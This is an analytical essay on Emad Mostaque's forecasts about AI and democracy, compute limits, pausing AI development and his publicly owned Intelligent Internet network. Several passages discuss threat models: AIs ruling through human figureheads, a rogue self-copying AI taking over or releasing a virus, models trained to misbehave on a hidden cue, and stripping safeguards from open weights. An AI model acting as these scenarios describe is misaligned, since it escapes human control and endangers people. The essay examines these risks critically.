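In 2023, Mostaque asked on the BBC what democracy is when something exists that is more capable than us. He answered in *AI Will END Democracy, And We Aren't Going To Stop it* that democracy is "basically in its final decade or two." He expects AIs to think faster than politicians, be more persuasive, copy themselves and never die, and he expects the first ones to rule through a human figurehead. His forecast is about who makes the decisions, so it could come true while elections continue. A few minutes later he said that democracy is already dead, which makes it hard to know what would prove the forecast wrong.

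These dates are also hard to reconcile. If AI can outmanoeuvre any group of humans by the mid-2030s, it is unclear why some governments would hold out until the 2060s. He may be using short deadlines for technology and longer ones for institutions, which he thinks change slowly.

### How much computing power superintelligence needs

Mostaque's short timeline depends on his view that superintelligence needs no more computing power than the world already has. He draws an analogy with image generators. Engineers train them by adding noise to a picture until nothing recognisable is left, and the model learns to reverse the process. Early versions did this in many small steps. Stable Diffusion 3 needs fewer because its training method, rectified flow, teaches it a nearly straight route from noise to picture. Mostaque thinks genius is similar, in that a brilliant person sees a shorter route to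 the answer rather than doing more calculation than others.

Shapira supported him with the example of Einstein's brain, which ran on about 20 watts. At that rate, a brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours by the age of 30, roughly what an American home uses in six months. The example shows that great intelligence can run on little energy, but not that engineers know how to build it. The brain's design took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

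Recent progress gives Mostaque more direct support. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 5 × 10^23 in three years. Mostaque said on Into the Impossible that today's leading models already fall below the limit of 10^27 operations that people had discussed for a pause. His point holds even for the best-known American threshold, the 10^26 operations in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that were the best available.

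But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies need it to run the experiments that lead to more efficient methods, and small models often learn from the output of large ones. We also can't infer what a new ability will cost to build from the falling price of existing ones. Mostaque's own attempt to show a small model making a great discovery is not yet convincing. In May 2026 he said his team's AI could derive general relativity from what physicists knew before 1911, but when he described the work on Into the Impossible, he said the team had not fully checked whether the training data included later physics.

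### Whether to slow down

If Mostaque is right about computing power, the pause he supported in 2023 would now be much harder to enforce. The Future of Life Institute suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above a certain size, since size was a good guide to a model's power. Zvi thought the six-month pause would achieve little directly but would help companies learn to cooperate. He thought limits were best applied to large training runs, because they are slow and expensive and need specialised equipment, while a rogue group could easily do most of the later work. Mostaque now thinks small groups can do the training too. He told Shapira that stopping the construction of data centres was "not good enough anymore."

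Shapira asked him about a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone. It wants an international treaty to create an off switch for AI development that countries could agree to use later. Mostaque said this would be valuable but had probably come too late. He argued that governments see no reason to act while AI seems to be a tool for doing taxes, and that once it looks like a weapon, each must have it first. A nuclear bomb needs rare materials and a long supply chain, but an AI model is a file that anyone can copy. He also said, without giving evidence, that AI companies guard their files so badly that we should assume China, Russia and North Korea already have them.

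Shapira agreed that a pause would be hard to negotiate. But both men thought superintelligence could kill everyone no matter who built it, and Shapira saw bad security as a reason to stop building dangerous models. He compared Mostaque to Musk, who fears AI and responds by building another one. Mostaque accepted that his own system could go rogue, but thought openness made this less likely. They disagree mainly about politics. Mostaque takes the race as a given and tries to work around it, while Shapira thinks people with these fears should try to stop it.

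Mostaque had heard a similar argument at the Abundance Summit panel that became EP 96. According to the same summary, Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, said nobody could slow AI down because companies feared losing and wanted the enormous prize. Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, told the optimists that benefits and risks come together, since a model that can teach biology can also explain how to make a biological weapon. He wanted society to work harder on its defences. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was less worried about people competing with machines, because he thinks the two are already merging. Mostaque argued that open models save computing power, since others don't have to train their own. By 2026 his view of a pause was close to Gawdat's.

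Keating asked Mostaque and Yampolskiy to imagine a button that could either stop all frontier training permanently or release every leading model to the public. Mostaque chose the permanent pause, although he had made his name by giving a model away. He didn't think such a button could exist. Yampolskiy thinks governments have to make one: "We either do it or we die." He believes self-interest could persuade them, because nobody gains from a system that kills its makers, and narrow AI tools could provide 90 percent or more of the benefits.

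Yampolskiy also asked how it made sense to believe in a 50 percent risk of extinction and then give powerful AI to everyone, including psychopaths. Mostaque agreed about the danger but said the technology was coming anyway. The dispute faded when Mostaque described his products as "narrow tools". Yet he had told Shapira that his company was building a general-purpose agent, so Yampolskiy may have dropped his objection too easily.

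Mostaque saw some role for regulation. He told Keating, who doubted that global rules ever work, that treaties already limit nuclear and biological weapons. He thought governments might be able to restrict the very largest training runs, and campaigners could ask investors such as SoftBank to stop funding them. He also thought the public might need a shock, like the news in 2020 that Tom Hanks had Covid.

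Pressure to slow down grew over the following months. On 28 July 2026, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Mostaque was the guest on Moonshots EP 288, *Should we slow down AI progress?*, recorded on 10 September. The episode notes list warnings from AI companies, a researcher's claim that we are "gambling with our lives" and calls for slower development, but they do not include anyone's answer to the title question.

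In April he had told Shapira that no country or company would agree to stop: "No one's gonna do it." By the time of EP 288, OpenAI had paused its frontier training, which he had discussed with the panel in August. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk had backed the call. These leaders were more willing to slow down than Mostaque had expected five months earlier, though a voluntary pause is much easier to abandon than a treaty, and none of their companies can commit China to slowing down.

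## Open models and publicly owned AI: his proposed remedy

Mostaque's remedy for both lost wages and rogue AI is to give everyone an AI that no private company controls. He has called this open AI since 2022 but has changed what he means by "open".

### From downloads to public ownership

At Stability, openness meant anyone could download the models. Mostaque traces the idea to his Covid-19 project in 2020. He told Shapira that AI labs promised him tools and then withheld almost all of them, for safety or commercial reasons, so he wanted models that nobody could withhold. By his count, people downloaded Stability's models about 300 million times.

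By December 2024 Mostaque wanted developers to publish their training data as well as their models. He complained to Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that the most popular open models were Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that nobody outside the company knew what was in them. Someone could train a model to misbehave on a hidden cue, and users would struggle to detect it. He also wanted to spread the work across national computing centres, smaller centres for fields such as medicine, and assistants on people's own devices, and to fund it with a cryptocurrency.

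In July 2025 he added public ownership to his remedy. In Moonshots EP 184, *Intelligent Internet Vision and AI Disruption*, he proposed that each country have one company, owned by local people and institutions, to run the computers. Although decentralisation had been his slogan a year earlier, he now said AI agents needed a neutral network that did not have to be fully decentralised.

His reason has consistently been that people will depend on AI that teaches their children, treats their illnesses and advises their governments, and that they shouldn't have to trust a private owner. "No one is trustworthy enough to have control over this technology," he told Shapira.

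Mostaque said on Moonshots that AI for regulated fields such as health and education had to be open, but that openness mattered much less in other fields. He was content to let others build the most brilliant systems. Those systems are also the most likely to become uncontrollable, so his case for openness is stronger as a response to corporate power than to the risk of extinction.

### How the network would work

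In *Intelligent Internet Whitepaper*, Mostaque proposes starting with twelve "national champions", each running a large cluster of AI chips, and adding more until every country has one. He now talks about state champions, which could serve a single American state. On Moonshots he estimated that each would need 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The champions would earn Foundation Coins in roughly the way that miners earn bitcoins. Bitcoin miners race to solve a numerical puzzle, which uses a lot of electricity and produces nothing except a secure record of payments. Champions would do useful computing instead, under a system that Mostaque calls proof of benefit:

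1. A champion answers people's questions, trains a model, cleans data or coordinates agents.
2. Software scores the work, and the champion puts the score on a digital receipt.
3. A champion adds the receipt to a block, which is a batch of transactions.
4. The champions vote. If those holding at least two-thirds of the deposits approve the block, the network issues new coins.

A champion that cheats loses part of its deposit. Others can challenge a receipt, and software then repeats the check. This proves that a computer did the work, but not that anyone needed it. A champion could collect coins for answering questions from its own agents. Bitcoin avoids this problem because nobody has to judge whether solving the puzzle was useful.

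Champions would sell their coins to pay for more computing. Mostaque said on Moonshots that all the proceeds would go to public purposes, starting with supercomputers for problems such as cancer and autism. Under his whitepaper, only a share of each reward would go to a common treasury, which would destroy some of the coins and give the rest as grants. The size of that share is still to be decided.

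Buyers also need a reason to want the coins. He describes each one as "collateralized by a verifiable slice of cognition", but a coin's owner can't claim a finished calculation the way a lender can claim collateral. Some people would need coins to pay fees or back local currencies. Apart from this demand, the price would depend on what buyers expected others to pay later.

Even a successful coin would not fund the system indefinitely. Mostaque thought free AI might cost about $1 a month per person, or $96 billion a year for 8 billion people. Bitcoin was worth about $2.2 trillion when he spoke. If all Foundation Coins sold for that much in total, they would cover the cost for about 23 years. But he caps the supply at 21 million coins and expects more than 99 percent of them to exist about twelve years after launch. After that, champions would have to rely mainly on fees or other income.

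### What each person would get

Universal basic AI would give everyone an agent and a free daily allowance of computing. People would open an account by creating a digital key on their own device, without showing identification. They could get a larger allowance by proving they were human or by lending the network their computer's spare capacity. They could also connect any paid accounts they had with other AI companies.

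The whitepaper allows one account per person, but the network cannot enforce that without checking people's identities. Mostaque would limit unverified accounts to the basic allowance, but someone with many accounts would still collect the allowance on each one.

Citizens would also own the shares in their state champion, which would operate like a local utility. Mostaque told Shapira that governments wouldn't know what to do and that private companies had the wrong incentives. The value of ownership would depend on rules that the whitepaper lacks, such as whether people could sell their shares and who would appoint the managers. Under the whitepaper, vacant places go to champions based on their deposit, technical readiness and expected reliability, whether or not citizens own them.

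He also told Shapira that he wanted to invest in "the AI company of New York". Citizens may lose control of such a company if outsiders can buy in. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many sold them cheaply to insiders.

On Moonshots, Mostaque went further and proposed local currencies, which people would receive for being citizens and for using AI to help their community. He prefers this to a universal basic income because he expects tax revenue to collapse along with wages. But shops and landlords would have to accept the new money, and he wants to tie its value to Foundation Coin, whose price could swing as widely as Bitcoin's.

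### The currency becomes a later step

In July 2025, Mostaque made the coin the first step of *Master Plan (open source, not so secret)*, before agents, coordination software and public datasets. He said on Moonshots that his team had been mining since January and hoped to release the coin soon, and he agreed to launch it on the show. He wanted coin sales to start funding medical supercomputers that year.

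In April 2026 he told Shapira that setting up state champions and giving people free AI mattered more than the plan for money. He said of that plan, "who knows if we'll get there with the time that we have," but he still expected champions to mine coins eventually. An anonymous review of the project, *Intelligent Internet*, listed no blockchain or token that month, and Intelligent Internet's *The Blog* showed no launch by about May.

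Putting working software before a currency makes sense, but coin sales were supposed to pay for the computers. Without those sales, the champions need money from taxpayers, customers or investors, and investors usually expect shares.

The company has released a lot of software in the meantime, including an open agent, research tools and datasets. But the web version of its chat service comes with models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI already connected, so it relies for much of its reasoning on the kind of companies Mostaque doesn't want people to depend on. He argues that state champions could become some of those companies' biggest customers and so influence their behavior.

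### The medical model

Mostaque's best evidence that public AI could be cheap is a small medical model. On Moonshots he said it had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and ran on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. He said it scored 47 or 48 percent on HealthBench, ahead of GPT-4.5 and of doctors, who scored 15 percent.

OpenAI made HealthBench from 5,000 health conversations and had doctors write the marking criteria. Intelligent Internet's published results support most of his claim about the score. *II-Medical-8B* reports 40 percent for the first version, and *II-Medical-8B-1706* reports 46.8 percent for the June 2025 update. But Arora, Wei and Soskin, who helped create the test, had already reported 60 percent for OpenAI's o3. Another small model has since done better, according to Wizwand's leaderboard *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench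 Overall*.

| Model | HealthBench score (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32 | Arora and colleagues |
| II-Medical-8B | 40.0 | Intelligent Internet |
| Qwen3-8B, the model it started from | 42.3 | Intelligent Internet |
| II-Medical-8B-1706 | 46.8 | Intelligent Internet |
| A tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters | 52.9 | Wizwand |
| o3 | 60 | Arora and colleagues |

Most of the medical model's ability came from Qwen, whose hidden training data Mostaque had criticised. After the first round of medical training, the model scored slightly lower on this test than the model it started from, and the updated version scored only 4.5 points higher than that starting model. He said on Moonshots that he planned to train a replacement from scratch.

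In April 2026 he made a bigger claim, telling Shapira that "last summer" his team had trained a 7-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-5 and all human doctors. The company's 7-billion model, Intelligent Internet's *II-Medical-7B-Preview* (2025), dates from April 2025, so he probably meant the June update, which has 8 billion. That model did not beat GPT-5 on HealthBench. He may have mixed up two tests, since his model scored 46.8 percent on the standard HealthBench and OpenAI reported 46.2 percent for GPT-5 on HealthBench Hard, a much more difficult set of questions.

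The comparison with doctors is also weaker than it sounds, because HealthBench scores written replies, while doctors do much of their work by examining patients. The company warns that II-Medical-8B is "not suitable for medical use". Mostaque had hoped to release a free app by about July 2026 that could check any medical decision. Still, the 4-billion-parameter model's score supports his point that small, specialised models can do surprisingly well.

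He was also broadly right when he forecast in 2023 that people would have ChatGPT on their phones, without an internet connection, by the end of 2024. OpenAI released no such app, but Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, released in April 2024, ran offline on an iPhone and scored close to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on standard tests.

### AI for governments

SAGE, the Sovereign AI Governance Engine, is the public part of the plan that has progressed furthest. It is meant to let governments simulate policies before adopting them. The FII Institute (2025), a Saudi organisation, launched it in Riyadh on 30 October 2025. Diamandis sits on the institute's board and announced SAGE with Mostaque, according to Intelligent Internet's *II-Agent Beta Now Open*.

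Mostaque told Shapira that the first few dozen institutions would have SAGE around June 2026 and that his company would publish all the code in September. He said dozens of nations had already lined up, but named none. As of about May, the company's blog listed no release. Publishing the code would let outsiders inspect the advice governments receive, but officials would still have to decide when to ignore it.

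That is one of the concerns of Mostaque's *Common Wealth* (2026), a set of four papers totalling 179 pages:

- *Personhood in the Intelligence Age* bases personhood on being born into the human line, so no AI could qualify, however capable it became.
- *Intelligent Economics* treats shared expectations as the last scarce resource once machines can produce nearly everything.
- *The Last Court* warns that AI could improve every measurable part of the law while concentrating the power to enforce it.
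- *The Last Republic* warns against an AI that governs well, because people might lose the ability to replace it.

In *The Last Court*, Mostaque proposes judging any reform by whether it spreads force among independent hands or concentrates it. His own network would do some of both. Twelve champions would spread computing more widely than a handful of AI companies do. But under his whitepaper, a council of fifteen AI agents would eventually control what counts as a benefit. The agents would analyse proposals and vote, and humans would then sign the decisions. If the signers can't realistically refuse, the network would have the problem he describes in *The Last Republic*.

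### Could it stop a rogue AI?

Shapira asked how any of this would help if someone built an AI far more capable than people. Mostaque replied that an attacker needs roughly as much computing power as the whole Bitcoin network to disrupt it, and that a rogue AI would similarly have to overcome a worldwide network of agents.

The analogy holds for attacks on the network's own records. Many separate computing centres would also be harder to disable than one, and open models could help defenders. Mostaque said on Into the Impossible that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had used an open Chinese model called GLM to defend itself against a new OpenAI model. He said the leading closed models were less useful for this because their makers had restricted their cybersecurity abilities.

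But Bitcoin's computing power protects only its record of payments. Thieves have stolen billions of dollars' worth of bitcoins from exchanges and private wallets without overpowering the network. Shapira similarly objected that a rogue AI could find another way to take over the world. Mostaque replied that the real contest was between one AI that copies itself and a combined system of humans and AIs. He hoped the combined system would be more robust, but he did not explain how it would stop, for example, the release of a deadly virus.

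His design also drops the need to match the network's computing power, which makes Bitcoin expensive to attack. Champions would approve blocks by voting, so an attacker would need to control enough of them. The whitepaper's guarantees hold only while dishonest champions have less than a third of the deposits. If the twelve deposits were equal, corrupting four champions would be enough to void those guarantees. All twelve would run the same software, so a single flaw might expose them all.

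The analogy also conflicts with his own view of superintelligence. Mostaque thinks an AI could become superintelligent with very little computing power. He also thinks the public sector has less than 1 percent of the world's AI chips. Having more computers would be a poor defence if superintelligence needs so little computing power, and if it needs more, private companies would still have far more computers than the public network.

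Mostaque also hopes that AI advisers could help governments see the danger sooner, that personal agents could protect people from manipulation, and that models trained openly on ethics could behave better. These hopes are more plausible than the Bitcoin analogy, but they depend on governments listening and on the training working. When Shapira asked what P(doom) would be if everyone supported the plan, Mostaque said he found it hard to see it falling below 30 or 40 percent.

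By his estimate, full adoption would reduce the risk by 10 to 20 percentage points and leave most of it in place. A reduction of that size would be worth an enormous effort if the numbers were reliable. But he gives no calculation for either figure, and full adoption is unlikely. If it had a one in ten chance of happening, and partial adoption had no benefit, the plan would lower his estimate of the risk by only one or two points.

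### Models that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights creates a risk that public ownership does not remove. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can fix it, block a user or switch the model off. Once a developer publishes the weights, people can keep the flawed version and remove its safeguards. Mostaque told Shapira that a dangerous AI is a file anyone can copy, which is also a reason not to publish the weights.

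Under Mostaque's whitepaper, a group of AI guardians could stop his network from producing new blocks in an emergency, but they could not delete a model from someone's laptop.

The usual defence of open software is that many people can find and fix its faults. Yampolskiy told Mostaque on Into the Impossible that this works for printer drivers, but not for an agent that nobody understands or controls. Publishing the training data would help researchers look for poisoned examples, as Mostaque wants. They still could not learn from the data everything the finished model might do, and they might find a fault only after thousands of people had copied the model.

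If dangerous models will spread anyway, as Mostaque argues, secrecy is less effective. But a few governments with stolen copies are less dangerous than millions of people with free ones, and even a year's delay would give defenders time to prepare. His case for open release is weakest for general-purpose agents that can write code, use a browser and direct other agents, such as the one Intelligent Internet has already published. It is much stronger for a model that answers medical questions, which could do only limited harm in the wrong hands.
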